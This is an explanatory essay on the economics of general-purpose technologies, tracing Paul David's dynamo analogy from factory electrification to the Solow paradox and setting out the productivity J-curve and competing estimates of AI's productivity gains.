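# The electricity dynamo analogy and the AI productivity J-curve

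## How factories electrified, and why David compared it with computers

The Solow paradox is the mismatch between the rapid spread of computers and the weak growth of measured productivity in the same years. It is named after the MIT economist Robert Solow, who remarked in 1987: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, offered one answer in 1989 and 1990 with the dynamo analogy. He argued that electric power had gone through a similar phase around 1900, when generators (then called dynamos) and motors were already familiar but factory productivity was growing slowly. The large gains came only in the 1920s, after manufacturers had rebuilt their plants around the motor. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson applied the argument to artificial intelligence in 2017, and in 2021 they published a model,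 the productivity J-curve, of how such a transition distorts the statistics.

Discussions of the subject often conflate three claims, each of which can be true without the others. Real gains may arrive late because users must first build what the technology needs to work well (an implementation lag). Official statistics may omit part of what firms invest in the meantime, which makes measured productivity growth too low at first and too high later (the J-curve). A firm that adopts the technology may do worse before it does better (a firm-level dip). The history of electrification is mostly relevant to the implementation lag.

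### Productivity and its residual

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth left over after subtracting growth in measured capital and labour, each weighted by its share of income. Suppose output grows 3% in a year, capital grows 4% with a one-third share, and hours of labour grow 1% with a two-thirds share. Then:

TFP growth = 3% − (1/3 × 4%) − (2/3 × 1%) = 1%

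Output per hour in this example grows 2%. Half of that comes from extra capital per hour of work and the other half is TFP. TFP is a remainder, so it includes any errors in measuring output, capital or labour, although economists often treat it as a measure of technical progress.

The remainder had nearly vanished by the time Solow made his remark. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, a later restatement of his case, David (2000) put American TFP growth at about 1.4% a year from 1890 to 1966 and at 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989. Some economists blamed faulty statistics, and others thought enthusiasts had oversold the computer. David saw some truth in both explanations, but he thought the economy was in the middle of a long and costly transition.

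David's argument rests on the idea of a general-purpose technology, which spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Almost every list of such technologies includes steam, electricity and computing. They usually need intangible capital alongside them, meaning lasting assets without physical form, such as redesigned processes, trained staff and know-how. Official statistics leave out much of this capital.

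### From one engine to a motor on every machine

The fullest account of what changed on the factory floor is *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), by the energy analyst Warren Devine. Devine writes that a typical nineteenth-century factory had one steam engine or water wheel. It turned iron or steel shafts, usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter countershafts and then to the machines, which therefore stood in rows parallel to the shafts. Other belts passed through holes in the ceiling to the floors above.

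The whole system of shafts and belts turned from morning to night, even when few machines were in use. Keeping the shafts moving took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power, and a broken shaft could stop work in a whole room. Workers had to tighten belts and, in a large plant, fill thousands of drip oilers.

The first electric motors changed little of this. From about 1883, manufacturers put a motor where the steam engine had been and left the shafts and belts alone. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. This arrangement suited small users, because small steam engines were inefficient, and it let mills use water power from some distance away. For a large factory with a good steam engine, electricity often cost more than steam.

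In the 1890s some firms switched to group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft serving one cluster of machines. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. A foreman could stop one department without stopping the rest, and friction wasted less power. Coal consumption typically fell by 20 to 25%, but fuel for power made up only 0.5 to 3% of the cost of the product, so the saving was worth less than 1% of that cost.

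Under the last arrangement, unit drive, every machine had its own motor. The motors cost more because each had to meet its machine's peak demand, whereas a shared motor only had to meet the average demand of its group. Total motor capacity was often five to seven times as large. Lower spending on energy, maintenance and shafting might roughly cover the extra cost.

Manufacturers did it anyway because machines no longer had to stand where the shafts were. They could place machines in the order of the work, so that materials moved through the plant without doubling back. With the ceiling clear, overhead cranes could reach any part of the floor. Lighting improved, machines ran at steadier speeds, and a firm could extend a building without redesigning its power system. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor area. Moving materials cost far more than power.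 A 1934 estimate put handling at over 20% of the average factory's wage bill.

F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports in 1901 and found that output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. His evidence was testimony from engineers and early enthusiasts at technical meetings, so it probably overrepresents successes.

Most of these benefits were hard to get in an old building. A multi-storey mill with walls braced to carry shafting was the wrong shape for a production line. In *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, David and Wright (2003) link the full gains to new single-storey plants, which were also lighter and cheaper to build. Under group drive, firms often just added motors to the equipment they already had, so they paid for two systems without reorganising either.

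For a long time nobody could test this account factory by factory, because the manufacturing census's manuscript returns for those years no longer exist. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, instead used state reports on 714 North Carolina cotton mills between 1905 and 1926. He compared each mill before and after electrification, and with mills that did not electrify, and found that electrification raised labour productivity by 10% and TFP by 9%. Since the two figures are so close, extra machinery and power per worker cannot explain much of the gain. Electrified mills also did not run more night shifts or make noticeably better cloth. Damron concludes that they must have rearranged the work, although his data do not directly record layouts.

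He also found a much larger advantage for mills that ran on electricity alone than for those that kept some steam or water power. That fits the story well, but the comparison is between different mills, and newer or better-run ones may have been more likely to electrify fully. The 9% is an average over all the years after a mill electrified, so it could easily mask a firm-level dip in the first year.

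### Why it took forty years

Edison's first central generating stations date from 1881. The share of American factory horsepower supplied by electric motors then rose as follows (the figures for the first three dates are David's, and the rest are Devine's).

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive |
|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5% |
| 1899 | about 5% |
| 1904 | about 11% |
| 1909 | about 25% |
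| 1919 | about 53% |
| 1929 | about 78% |

Atack and Bateman's horsepower series, *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*, gives nearly the same shares for 1899, 1904 and 1909. These figures don't distinguish a motor turning a line shaft from a motor on a single lathe, so they overstate how far the useful change to unit drive had gone. Devine could find no survey of unit drive, so he relied on textbooks, trade debates and machine designs, and judged that it became the usual arrangement only after the First World War.

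David and Wright attribute most of the delay in electrification before the 1920s to old equipment and buildings that still worked. The owner of a steam-powered mill had already paid for the engine, the shafting and the building, so replacing them made sense only if the full cost of building and running a new factory was lower than the cost of running the old one. Firms building from scratch did not face this comparison, so electrification went at the pace of factory construction, which picked up in the favourable investment climate of the 1920s. David and Wright suspect that the First World War had held back investment and left American industry with more catching up to do.

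Electricity also had to become cheap, which took a long time. By David's figures, its real price fell only 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, then 6.8% a year over the following decade and 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. Steam turbines and long-distance transmission favoured large central stations, and changes in regulation freed utilities from town governments and helped them raise capital for regional networks. In 1909 factories generated 64% of the power for their own motors, but by 1919 they were buying 57% of it.

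Damron found that North Carolina factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to have electrified than those farther away. Corporations electrified more often than partnerships or sole owners, mainly because they had more capital.

Engineers, toolmakers and customers also had to learn how to use individual motors. Most engineers in the 1890s advised against them for all but the largest machines, and a General Electric engineer still defended group drive for many uses in 1926. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts. By 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted 30% of their models to take a motor, and a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors only as a trend. Alternating-current motors were cheap and sturdy but ran at a fixed speed, so they were a poor fit until factories adopted more specialised machines. Customers also needed help,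 and from 1905 the Detroit Edison Company lent motors to manufacturers and did the engineering and installation free of charge.

Some countries electrified their factories in less than the forty years it took the United States, which went first. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. Japanese factories were already more electrified than American ones by 1930. David and Wright argue that British and Japanese firms moved faster because they could adopt a developed technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. Many small Japanese workshops had also never mechanised, so they had little existing equipment to protect.

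### The surge of the 1920s

TFP in American manufacturing grew by 0.2% a year between 1909 and 1919, by 5.3% a year between 1919 and 1929, and by a little under 2% a year between 1929 and 1937. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups in the 1920s. According to the series Devine used, output per unit of capital halved between 1879 and 1919, then rose by half in ten years. One would expect that rise if firms were getting rid of shafting and pushing more material through the same plant.

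The timing has a partly mechanical explanation. David pointed out that a cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on TFP growth only after it has passed the halfway mark in its spread. A simple version of the algebra goes like this. Let the new method use a fraction *θ* less input per unit of output than the old one, and let *s* be the share of output made with it. Average input per unit is then 1 − *θs*, and TFP grows at the rate at which that average falls:

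TFP growth = *θ* × (yearly rise in *s*) ÷ (1 − *θs*)

If adoption follows the usual S-shaped curve, *s* rises fastest at 50%. The whole expression peaks a little later because its divisor keeps shrinking. With a saving of 30% and a standard logistic curve, it peaks when the new method accounts for about 54% of output. Electric motors passed 50% of factory drive around 1919.

It is less settled how much of the surge electricity explains. Growth of 5.3% a year for a decade raises TFP by about 68%. If every American factory had gone from no electricity to full use in those ten years and gained the 9% that Damron measured, electricity would explain about a sixth of the rise. With Crocker's 20 to 30%, it would explain between a third and a half. Both estimates are generous, since motors already drove half the machinery in 1919. On the other hand, cotton mills may have had less to gain than, say,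 engineering works, and comparing a mill with its own past leaves out whatever an entirely new plant could achieve.

Formal growth accounting gives a similar range. Damron reports that David's 1990 article and a later study credit electrification with between a quarter and a half of manufacturing TFP growth from 1919 to 1929. In the later study, *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (2019), Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer also rebuilt the underlying estimates for 38 industries and found that TFP in the whole economy had grown more slowly than economists had thought. In an earlier version, Bakker and colleagues rejected the idea that four "great inventions" had caused most of that growth.

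David and Wright call a narrowly technological explanation inadequate. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and Congress then restricted it. After 1920 the hourly wage in industry was 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier in hiring, kept workers longer and had good reason to save labour. Ford's assembly methods spread in the same years. Electric power suited all of these changes, so it is hard to separate its effect from theirs.

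Manufacturing TFP growth also rose abroad, from 0.6% a year before the war to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937 in Britain, and from 2.2% to 4.3% in the 1920s in Japan. Neither country had America's immigration shock, which suggests a more general cause, and electrification is a good candidate. But the British acceleration was far smaller than the American one, even though Britain ended up with much the same share of electric power, so the size of the gain depended on more than electric motors.

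### What David claimed for the comparison

David wrote in *Computer and Dynamo*, the long 1989 version of his argument, that people in 1900 might well have said that dynamos were "everywhere but in the economic statistics". Figures in his later restatement give the comparison some support. Computers supplied 0.56% of the services that American businesses drew from their durable equipment in 1979, 4.9% in 1985 and 13.8% in 1990. So when Solow made his remark, computers had spread about as far as electric drive had at the start of the century, about twenty years before its big effect on productivity.

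He also likened organisations' use of personal computers to group drive, where firms bought new capital, kept the old and left the organisation as it was. In the 1980s personal computers displaced equipment built for one task, such as the dedicated word processor. Many offices then ran them as terminals for a mainframe they already owned, or gave staff new software without changing how work passed from one person to another. Writing a letter came to involve style sheets, file servers and backups.

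David warned in 1989 that the parallel would have many limitations if read very literally. By 2000 other writers had begun to draw forecasts from it, and he objected. He thought close numerical matches between the two episodes were more likely than not to be coincidences. The history could justify saying in 1990 that it was too soon to be disappointed, but it could not show that a surge had to follow, or when, because the path depended on private decisions and public policies that nobody had yet made. Some of the money spent during a transition also goes into approaches that fail.

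This makes the argument easier to defend but harder to test. The lack of productivity gains in 1990 did not prove that computers had failed, but the gains would also have been missing if computers were never going to raise productivity.

David thought measurement error explained part of the productivity slowdown, but not all of it. Official price indexes overstate inflation and so understate the growth of real output. He tried a generous correction, adding 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points a year to growth after 1966 and nothing to growth before. TFP growth for 1966 to 1989 was still only 0.64 to 1.14%, below the earlier rate of 1.4%. The economy's shift towards services, where output is hard to measure, explained about 12% of the slowdown in labour productivity.

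David took new products more seriously. Statisticians tend to add a new good to the price index late, after its price has fallen fastest, and computers were helping firms to launch new goods more often. By his rough estimate, new products rose from 9% to 46% of an average American supermarket's stock between the mid-1970s and 1992. Conveniences such as round-the-clock telephone booking for flights hardly registered in measured output. So computers could be making their own benefits harder to measure, on top of the real delay in productivity gains. These corrections all concern the value of what firms sell. His calculations do not count as capital the new skills and forms of organisation that he thought a transition required, although firms spend heavily to create them.

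## The productivity J-curve: how unmeasured investment distorts the statistics

By 2017 economists had a new version of Solow's paradox to explain. Computers had become about as good as people at labelling photographs, yet American labour productivity had grown only 1.3% a year since 2005, down from 2.8% a year between 1995 and 2004. Productivity growth had slowed in almost every other rich country too. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson considered four explanations in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (2019), first circulated in 2017.

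The hopes for AI might be false. Nuclear power never became too cheap to meter, and in 1967 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected the problem of artificial intelligence to be largely solved within a generation. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors took this possibility seriously, but they thought even a few existing technologies could make a visible difference. If self-driving vehicles cut the number of professional drivers in the United States from 3.5 million to 1.5 million over ten years, labour productivity would grow about 0.17 percentage points a year faster.

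Alternatively, the statistics might have missed benefits that people already enjoyed, such as free online services. Several studies had found that this could not explain much of the slowdown, and statisticians had surely missed benefits of earlier inventions too. A few firms might also have been capturing the gains and wasting resources fighting over them. Two of the most profitable uses of AI at the time were targeting advertisements and trading securities, where one firm's gain is often another's loss. The gap between leading firms and the rest had widened, but nobody had shown that the waste was large enough to cancel out the gains.

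They preferred the remaining explanation, implementation lags, because the technology can then be promising and the statistics still right. Implementation lags also fit some history besides factory electrification. Computers took more than 25 years from the invention of the integrated circuit to reach their long-run share of business equipment. Online shopping made up 0.2% of American retail sales in 1999 and was only approaching 10% almost two decades later. In American data since 1948, productivity growth in one decade hardly predicts growth in the next, so a weak decade does not rule out a strong one after it.

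The most direct evidence on firms that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite is from Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003). *Computing Productivity* compared growth in computer capital with growth in productivity at 527 large American firms between 1987 and 1994, over periods of one year and longer. The contribution of computers was up to five times as large over five to seven years as over one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the benefits as peaking after about seven years, but that was the longest period that eight years of data could cover, so the benefits may have kept rising.

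Computers earned roughly a normal return over a single year, so these results show no sign of a firm-level dip. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitt's 2000 draft, the data included hardware but not software or computer staff. Part of the extra long-run return is presumably a return on that uncounted investment, and on the retraining and reorganisation that went with it.

### A real delay and a measurement error

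The same three economists then modelled how this hidden investment distorts the statistics in *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018), which they revised in 2020 and published in 2021. In slides with the same title, Syverson (2022) presents the argument about lags as earlier work and describes the J-curve separately, as a "(mis-)measurement phenomenon".

Syverson, in *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026), gives the example of a company that pays a team of employees to redesign its organisation around AI. If the same team had put up an office building, statisticians would have counted the building as investment, and so as output. They count the hours the team spends on the redesign, but not the new organisation it produces, so measured productivity is too low while the team is at work. Once the redesign is working, the company produces more with the same measured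 capital and labour, and the increase looks like TFP growth, although some of it is the return on unrecorded capital.

Perfect statistics would remove this error, but the company would still have to wait for the redesign to pay off. The error can also occur when a technology does not raise true TFP. If the redesign earns only an ordinary return, the company has traded output today for output later, and measured TFP growth still dips and recovers. A late rise in measured TFP is therefore weak evidence of a late technological gain.

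A company's own accounts usually have the same gap. If a company's sales per hour worked fall after it adopts AI, it may be doing worse or building something its accountants don't record.

### The formula

In the model, true output is everything that statisticians measure plus the unmeasured investment. The error in TFP growth is then:

measured − true TFP growth = *η*(*gA* − *gI*) + (1 − *η*) × *s* × *gU*

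The first part is the missing output, where *η* is unmeasured investment's share of true output, *gA* is measured TFP growth and *gI* is the growth of unmeasured investment. This part is negative when unmeasured investment grows faster than measured TFP. The second part is the missing input, where *s* is the income earned by the stock of unmeasured capital, relative to measured output, and *gU* is the growth of that stock. This part is positive when the stock is growing.

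Two invented cases show how the balance changes:

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Unmeasured investment's share of true output (*η*) | 2% | 3% |
| Measured TFP growth (*gA*) | 1% | 1.5% |
| Growth of unmeasured investment (*gI*) | 30% | 2% |
| Income of the unmeasured stock relative to measured output (*s*) | 1% | 5% |
| Growth of the unmeasured stock (*gU*) | 20% | 8% |
| Effect of missing output | −0.58 points | −0.02 points |
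| Effect of missing input | +0.20 points | +0.39 points |
| **Error in TFP growth** | **−0.38 points** | **+0.37 points** |

True TFP growth slows from 1.38% in the early case to 1.13% in the late one, while official TFP growth rises from 1% to 1.5%.

In the late case, firms put a larger share of output into unmeasured capital than before, but this investment has almost stopped growing, and the stock it built up has become large enough to matter. The 2017 paper includes a toy economy in which unmeasured investment rises for five years and then falls to nothing by the twelfth. Measured TFP growth is about 0.6 points too low in the first two years and roughly right in the third. It then becomes too high while investment is still rising, with the error reaching at most 0.3 points.

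The accounting alone does not guarantee a J shape, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues expect one because firms have to build unmeasured capital before they can use it. A new technology therefore starts with a lot of investment and very little accumulated capital. When the two eventually grow at similar rates, most of the error in measured productivity growth disappears.

### Inferring unmeasured capital from share prices

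The formula requires an estimate of how much investment the statistics miss. In the model, this estimate comes from what investors pay for firms. If a firm's computers would cost $1 million to replace but add $10 million to its market value, investors must also be paying for things that come with the computers, such as trained staff or better processes. In this example, the intangible multiplier is 10 and the implied unmeasured capital is $9 million.

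Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the multiplier for research and development (R&D) from about 268,000 yearly observations of listed American firms between 1962 and 2017. They related each firm's market value to its balance-sheet assets and its accumulated R&D spending. Each dollar of balance-sheet assets was associated with almost exactly $1 of market value, and each dollar of R&D with between $1.50 and $2.80, depending on the other factors they controlled for. A multiplier of about 2 is a fair summary.

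They had no comparable data on firms' computers and software, so they assumed a multiplier of 10. They based this mainly on an earlier study in which Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang had estimated about $12 of market value per dollar of computer capital. That estimate had a standard error of $4, so values from about $4 to $20 would be consistent with it. If firms put 1% of measured output into software, a multiplier of 10 implies unmeasured investment worth another 9% of output, while a multiplier of 2 implies only another 1%. They repeated the calculation with multipliers of 5, 3 and 2, which gave smaller corrections.

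The method requires investors to price firms correctly, at least on average. If the shares in the example above are a quarter too expensive, the computers really add $8 million of value and the unmeasured capital is $7 million, not $9 million. During a bubble, the method would count overpricing as unmeasured capital. The model also assumes perfect competition, so if investors are paying for expected monopoly profits, those profits will look like a return on unmeasured capital. Well-managed firms may also buy more computers and be worth more for other reasons. On the other hand, the method misses any unmeasured investment that does not accompany something measurable.

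There is some reason to worry about mispricing in practice. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the R&D multiplier separately for each year, it varied substantially, even though a firm's know-how probably changes fairly slowly. Mispricing would make any estimate of the J-curve's size unreliable, though it would not affect the logic behind the curve.

### What the correction does to the record

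For their estimates, they simplified the formula. Statisticians rarely observe the income of capital directly and usually take it to be whatever is left after wages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for this and assumed that the unmeasured stock grows at the same rate as measured capital, *gK*. That gives:

true TFP growth = (1 − *η*) × *gA* + *η*(*gI* − *gK*)

The assumption is reasonable for mature kinds of capital. It is least reasonable for a new technology, whose unmeasured stock should be growing much faster than the rest, and there it makes the upward correction too large. In the early case above, it would be too large by about 0.17 points if measured capital were growing 3% a year.

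Correcting for R&D makes almost no difference, even though firms spend so much on it, because investment in R&D has been steady for decades. In the simplified formula, *gI* is therefore close to *gK*, and the missing output and missing input nearly cancel. The correction lowers the level of TFP at the end of 2017 by 1.6%. With a multiplier of 10, correcting for computer hardware raises the level by 3.2% at the end of 2016, and correcting for software, where investment was still growing quickly, raises it by 12.4%.

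Together, the corrections put American TFP 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. These gaps built up over decades, so the yearly errors in TFP growth are much smaller. The gaps still imply that American firms created trillions of dollars in assets that never appeared in the national accounts.

One might expect such a large correction to explain why productivity growth fell after 2004, but it makes the fall bigger:

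| | 1995–2004 | 2005–2017 | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured TFP growth, per year | 1.63% | 0.40% | 1.23 points |
| Adjusted TFP growth, per year | 2.20% | 0.71% | 1.49 points |

Software investment boomed in the late 1990s, when official figures may have understated TFP growth by as much as 1.25 points a year. The correction therefore adds 0.57 points a year to the period of fast productivity growth and only 0.31 to the slowdown. Syverson points out that mismeasurement can explain the slowdown only if the statistics began to understate growth by more at around the time it started.

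This result assumes that the multiplier stayed constant. If each dollar of software came with more unmeasured investment after 2004, the correction for the later years would be larger. But the correction would have to be 1.8 points a year, about six times the estimate, to remove the slowdown entirely. The paper's figures are strong evidence that, at least up to 2017, unmeasured investment was not the reason for weak productivity growth.

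### Could AI investment have been hiding growth?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also asked whether AI might already be causing a new J-curve. American GDP grew 2.17% a year from 2010 to 2017, compared with 2.72% a year from 2000 to 2007. The difference is 0.55 percentage points, which equals $107 billion for a GDP of $19.5 trillion. They took this as the average yearly amount of unmeasured investment that would explain the whole slowdown.

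Measured corporate investment in AI was between $26 billion and $39 billion in 2016. For unmeasured investment to reach $107 billion, each measured dollar would need to come with between $2.70 and $4.10 of unmeasured investment. The intangible multiplier also counts the measured dollar, so it would be 3.7 to 5.1. They called this "not implausible", given estimates of about 12 for computers.

The $107 billion a year is a gap in the level of GDP, but the gap to be explained is in its growth. Suppose firms began in 2011 to divert $107 billion a year into AI projects that statisticians do not count. Measured GDP would be 0.55% too low in 2011, and growth that year would be 0.55 points too low. In 2012 GDP would again be about 0.55% too low, but its growth rate would be about right because the 2011 level was also too low. A constant amount therefore could not have kept growth down, and the J-curve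 formula gives the same result for TFP. When unmeasured investment is constant, *gI* is zero, and neither part of the formula can be negative as long as measured TFP and the unmeasured stock are not shrinking.

To take 0.55 percentage points off growth every year, unmeasured investment would have to rise by roughly $107 billion annually. After seven years it would reach about $750 billion a year. That is 19 to 29 times the measured AI investment of 2016, well above even the ratio for computers.

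Brynjolfsson and colleagues noted that AI investment had been much smaller only a few years earlier, so it was unlikely to explain much of the shortfall before 2017. Even for 2017, their calculation overstates AI's effect. Measured AI investment had grown by 300% in the three years to 2016, or almost 60% a year. If unmeasured investment grew at that pace and reached $107 billion in 2017, it would have risen by about $40 billion that year. That would have lowered measured growth by about 0.2 percentage points, which is noticeable but well short of 0.55 points.

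Syverson did a similar calculation for Australia in 2022 and described the result in terms of the level of GDP. AI investment there was about 1.9 billion Australian dollars. If each dollar came with $5 of unmeasured investment, true GDP would be 0.4% higher than the official figure. Forecasters expected AI investment to grow 24% a year, and at that rate official statistics would understate GDP growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

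AI investment is now far larger than in either calculation, so the effect could be larger too. Syverson (2026) thinks it is too early to know with much precision where AI is on its J-curve, while Brynjolfsson believes the economy is already moving from experiments with AI to practical use (Fortune, February 2026). For earlier technologies, Syverson writes, the period of understatement could last well over a decade. He concludes that slow measured growth, even with widespread adoption, would not show that AI was having no effect. As with computers in 1990, it would not show that AI was having an effect either. A rapid rise in firms' spending on retraining and reorganisation would be better evidence for a J-curve, because without such a rise the model gives no reason to think that official figures understate growth.

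## Objections to expecting the same delay from AI

### How much two episodes can show

In a 2017 paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues overlaid a chart of American labour productivity from 1890 to 1940 on one of the same measure since 1970, aligning 1915 with 1995. They call the earlier period the era of portable power, because both electricity and the internal combustion engine spread during it. In both eras, productivity grew slowly for about 25 years and then quickly for ten, in 1915–1924 and 1995–2004. Growth then slowed again, from 1924 to 1932 in the earlier era and after 2004 in the later one. In the earlier era it sped up a second time, to 2.7% a year between 1933 and 1940. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI could bring a similar second speed-up to the computer age, but add that the earlier one does not guarantee it.

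The comparison rests on only two cases, and their match depends partly on how the chart lines them up. Aligning 1915 with 1995 makes the two speed-ups coincide. The same 80-year gap would put the second wave between 2013 and 2020, but productivity growth was still weak when the chart appeared in 2017. The earlier second wave also began in 1933, at the bottom of the Great Depression, so some of that growth was probably recovery from the slump.

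The chart also fits poorly with David's account of the factories. Its first speed-up begins in 1915, but manufacturing TFP hardly grew between 1909 and 1919 and rose quickly only afterwards. When the chart's speed-up ends in 1924, the factory surge was only half over. There is also a selection problem, because economists mostly recognise a general-purpose technology by its later success. A technology that spread widely but never produced a surge would probably not be counted as one.

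The economic historian Nicholas Crafts added steam as a third case in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001). He estimated how much each technology had added to growth through investment in the new equipment, efficiency gains in producing it and, where he could measure them, TFP gains among its users.

| Technology | Period | Percentage points added to yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
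| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.01 |
| | 1830–1860 | 0.26 |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1929 | 0.56 |
| | 1919–1929 | 0.98 |
| Computing and communications, United States | 1974–1990 | 0.69 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.79 |
| | 1996–2000 | 1.86 |

Steam supports the idea of a long delay. James Watt improved the engine in 1769, but steam added almost nothing to growth until the railways of the 1830s. That delay lasted about sixty years, and steam's eventual contribution was roughly a quarter of electricity's in the 1920s. In all three cases the new technology added little at first, but the length of the delay and the size of the later contribution varied. Crafts thought the real puzzle was why economists had expected so much from computers so soon.

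### The dispute over computers

Before the computer boom, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel offered a simpler explanation in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited* (1994), arguing that computers were still too small a part of the capital stock to matter much. By Crafts's figures, computer hardware grew by 28.8% a year between 1974 and 1990 but earned only 1% of income. Multiplying the two gives a contribution to growth of about 0.29 percentage points a year.

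In *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (1998), Jack Triplett, a former chief economist of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, reviewed this argument and several others. He reports that Oliner and Sichel put computers at about 2% of the capital stock and their contribution to growth at about 0.2 points a year. Even if computers earned much higher returns than other equipment, their contribution would be only 0.3 or 0.4 points. Including software and computer staff did not change the conclusion.

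On this view, the gains arrive late only because it takes time to build up enough computers, and no reorganisation is needed. By the late 1990s, hardware earned 1.8% of income and was growing by 35.9% a year, so it contributed 0.65 percentage points to annual output growth. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, attributed about two-thirds of the speed-up in labour productivity to greater use of information technology and efficiency gains in making computers.

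Triplett and David both noted that the small-share argument explains why computers added little to output growth, but not why TFP, which excludes that contribution, had almost stopped growing.

Triplett did not accept David's explanation either. The price of computing power had fallen more than two thousandfold in about 45 years, and electricity had seen no comparable fall in price. He argued that people therefore adopted the two technologies in a different order. Electricity was at first too expensive to displace water power at existing mills, so it spread to new sites and new uses and replaced the old methods much later. Computers quickly replaced mechanical calculators and punched-card sorters. Since firms had taken up the most valuable uses first, each further use was worth less. As a student Triplett had queued for time on an expensive computer, but by 1998 the one on his desk was idle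 for much of the day. If he was right, there was no reason to expect a large gain from computers later.

In the paper he first drafted in 1999, David disputed the comparisons of both speed and price. Between 1899 and 1914, the horsepower of motors driving machinery on the factory floor rose by 26.2% a year relative to all mechanical power in factories. Computers' share of the services that firms drew from their equipment rose by 26.4% a year between 1979 and 1997. David used Sichel's estimate that the price of computer services, covering both hardware and software, fell by 7.9% a year from 1987 to 1993. The price of electric power fell by 7.0% a year from 1899 to 1948.

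Triplett's and David's comparisons both depend on their starting points. Triplett counted from the first commercial computers and looked at raw computing power, whereas David counted from the microprocessor of the early 1970s and looked at what users got from the whole package. David's nearly identical growth rates should also be treated with the suspicion he recommended for such coincidences. His better argument was that price alone does not determine the pace, because firms have to change so much else around the new machine.

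The boom of 1995–2004 went against Triplett's expectation that new uses of computers would be ever less valuable, but it does not prove David right. According to figures Crafts cites, TFP gains outside computer production added 0.51 percentage points a year to growth from 1974 to 1995 and 1.13 points from 1996 to 2000. Reorganisation could explain the rise, but so could the strong business cycle of those years, and nobody had managed to separate the two effects.

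### How large the gains could be

The length of the delay matters less if the gains at the end of it are small. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated them in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He relied on a version of Hulten's theorem, which says that a small cost saving in one part of the economy raises total productivity in proportion to the size of that part. If AI cuts the cost of tasks worth 5% of GDP by a tenth, TFP rises by 0.5%. Acemoglu's full calculation has four factors:

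TFP gain = share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI × share of those tasks where AI is worth its cost × labour cost saved × labour's share of the value of those tasks

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula a few months later. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, arrived at a figure ten times as large. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the two calculations side by side:

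| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| **TFP gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** | **about 10** |
| **Per year** | **0.07 points** | **0.68 points** | |

Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's differ most in the share of tasks exposed to AI. Acemoglu's 20% comes from a study of which tasks language models could speed up considerably. Aghion and Bunel preferred a study of the abilities each job requires, which gave about 60%. That study didn't weight tasks by their value, so Aghion and Bunel had to assume that the exposed tasks made up a similar share of GDP.

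For the second factor, both calculations start from research on computer vision, where AI was worth its cost for 23% of tasks. Aghion and Bunel assumed computing would keep getting 22% cheaper each year, which raises the share to about half within ten years. For labour costs, Acemoglu averaged gains of 14% for customer-service staff and 40% for people doing professional writing. Aghion and Bunel used 25% for customer service, the level staff reached after a few months, and added a study in which programmers gained 56%. Acemoglu left that study out because it tested such a narrow task.

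Aghion and Bunel make a strong point about costs, since a ten-year forecast should not hold the price of AI constant. Their 60% figure is harder to defend, because a job can require abilities that AI has without containing many tasks that AI would make 40% cheaper. Across all the inputs they considered plausible, the yearly productivity gain ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points.

The formula also requires someone to anticipate how work will change. An economist who applied it to factories in 1900, counting only the coal that group drive saved, would have forecast a gain of less than 1%, but the cotton mills that Damron studied gained 9%. The forecast would have omitted the benefit of moving the machines. Experiments that give workers an AI tool and otherwise leave their jobs unchanged could miss gains in the same way. Acemoglu worries that the early experiments could instead overstate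 gains, because they cover tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success, and AI may save less where the right decision depends on context.

Later estimates differ just as widely. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025) projects that the effect on annual productivity growth will peak at 0.2 percentage points in 2032. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) projects gains of up to 0.9 percentage points a year over the next decade.

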